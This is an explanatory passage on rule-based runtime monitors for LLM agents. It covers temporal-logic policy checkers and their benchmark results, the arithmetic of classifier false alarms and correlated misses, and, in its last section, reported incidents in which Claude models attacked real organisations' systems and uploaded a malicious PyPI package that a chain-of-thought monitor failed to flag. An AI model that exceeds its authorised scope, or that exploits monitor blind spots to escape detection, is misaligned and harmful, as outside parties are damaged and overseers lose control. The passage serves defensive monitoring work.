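*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents and write them in LTL for finite runs. This logic includes "eventually" and "until", but the paper's example rules have the form "if this condition holds, do not take this action". One forbids deleting confidential data without authorisation. On a benchmark of 3,110 recorded runs, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the violated rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe runs. At that rate, an operator with 20 harmless sessions a day would get about one false alarm a day. When ShieldAgent gave feedback to a web agent as it worked, the share of successful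 tasks that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on the code-hosting site GitLab.

Neither paper tests whether its rules are monitorable. ShieldAgent has a step called "verifiability refinement", but it checks whether each proposition in a rule is observable and can be marked true or false. R3 would pass, because anyone can observe tickets and answers.

Several newer systems also restrict themselves to the past and present:

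- Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write rules with past-time temporal operators in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. They proved that their checker agrees with the formal meaning of the rules. On a benchmark for tool-using agents, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls and guarded agents made none. When the agents received feedback about refused calls, their task success did not change significantly.
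- *Sapien* (2026) describes permitted sequences of calls with regular expressions that can also compare data values. It allows a call if the calls so far, including the new one, are the beginning of a permitted sequence. If the policy is "a refund, then an entry in the accounts", the agent can still stop after the refund, so this check covers only the safety part.
- *VIGIL* (2026) extends access-control rules with conditions on the order and history of calls, and translates each decision into a single solver query about the finite run.

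Rules of this kind are safety properties, so they need no monitorability test. *Kairos* (2026) can enforce more than safety properties because it holds back some effects until it can release or refuse them.

The question does arise for a language with "After", such as Agent-C's. Agent-C answers it by assuming that every run ends. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both models from 2025. Full compliance is expected because Agent-C refuses every non-compliant call. The increase in tasks completed within the policy is more informative. It rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

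*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) discusses the monitorability of conflicts between agents that share data, such as an agent reading the same item twice and getting different values. A completed history always shows whether such a conflict occurred, so a detector can be both sound and complete.

A set of rules can also contain mistakes. The benchmark policy in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules and many exceptions. To check that the rules together guarantee what their author intended, a language model tries to write a Lean proof that covers runs of any length. If Lean accepts the proof, the operator does not have to trust the model that wrote it.

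Ferrando points out that rule systems must also distinguish an attempt from its effect. Suppose the agent proposes an unapproved deletion and the rule system refuses it. A monitor for R1 that reads proposals will then output "violated" forever. If the system blocks every call while the verdict is "violated", it stops the agent permanently. Ferrando suggests checking instead whether the completed actions plus the proposed one would comply, and recording refused attempts separately. Restarting the monitor after each refusal would not work in general, because it could erase earlier approvals.

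### When a classifier supplies the events

The theory assumes that the monitor knows which events occurred. This is reasonable for deletions, since each one is a tool call with a known name. "Never send a customer a deceptive reply" is an equally simple safety property, $G\,\neg deceptive$, but logs don't record whether a reply is deceptive. A classifier, often another language model, has to judge each one. Sapien, for instance, uses a language model to decide some of its conditions. Even a theoretically sound monitor can then be wrong about whether a reply was deceptive, because it is sound only with respect to the classifier's labels.

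Small error rates add up over a long run. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless steps is

$$1 - (1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

| False-alarm rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

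The monitor's verdicts are final, so a single false alarm leaves the verdict at "violated" permanently. For R1, mistaking a harmless message for an approval is a worse classifier error, because the monitor then reports "satisfied" and stops checking for unapproved deletions.

False alarms also make real ones hard to find. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a harmful step, each session has 1,000 steps, and the classifier catches 90% of harmful steps. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per step, only about one in 700 sessions with an alarm contains a harmful step that the classifier caught.

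The ShieldAgent experiments show a similar effect across rules instead of steps. One baseline asked GPT-4o about each rule separately and flagged a run as soon as any rule appeared broken. It wrongly flagged 15% to 18% of safe runs. When asked once about the whole policy, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 7% of safe runs, but it also identified far fewer of the violated rules.

Real errors are rarely independent. A classifier that misreads one unusual customer may misread the whole conversation. If false alarms come in bursts of 50, an average rate of 0.1% per step gives only about a 2% chance of any false alarm in 1,000 steps, although the average number of false alarms is still one. The per-step rate alone only places that chance somewhere between 0.1% and 100%, so an operator has to measure false alarms over whole sessions.

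Correlated errors make missed violations more likely. If a classifier misses 10% of harmful steps independently, an agent that takes three harmful steps escapes detection 0.1% of the time. If whatever disguises the first step also disguises the others, the agent escapes 10% of the time.

Adding a second classifier has the same weakness. If an alarm requires both to agree, the chance of a false alarm in 1,000 steps falls from 63% to 0.1% when their errors are independent, but stays at 63% when they make the same mistakes. Requiring agreement also lets a harmful step through when either classifier misses it.

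The operator may also want to monitor the classifier, for example by requiring that its false-alarm rate over the last 1,000 steps stays below some limit. The fact-checking survey notes that past-time LTL has no arithmetic for such rates, so the operator would need a language that supports counting and arithmetic. People would also need to check a sample of the flagged steps, since the log alone does not show which alarms were false.

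### The test-range incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

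"Send no traffic outside the test range" is a safety property. The first outside connection makes the prefix bad, so monitorability was not the obstacle. Checking the property depends on which events the monitor observes. A monitor at the network boundary can compare the destination of every connection with a list of test machines, and a firewall can block connections to machines that are not on the list. Neither requires judging the model's intentions. Someone has to write the list, however, and none of the instructions stated which systems were in scope. Listing addresses is safer than listing names, because in one incident Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

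Anthropic found the incidents by searching records afterwards. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out a set that also had internet access, so it missed the fourth incident. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

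Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. ("Chain-of-thought monitorability", which concerns whether a model's written reasoning reveals its conduct, is a different concept from the monitorability in this reference.) These monitors caught the other incidents but missed the PyPI upload. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that the upload did no real harm. A second monitor reading the same reasoning could easily have made the same mistake. A check on destination addresses would not have depended on that reasoning.
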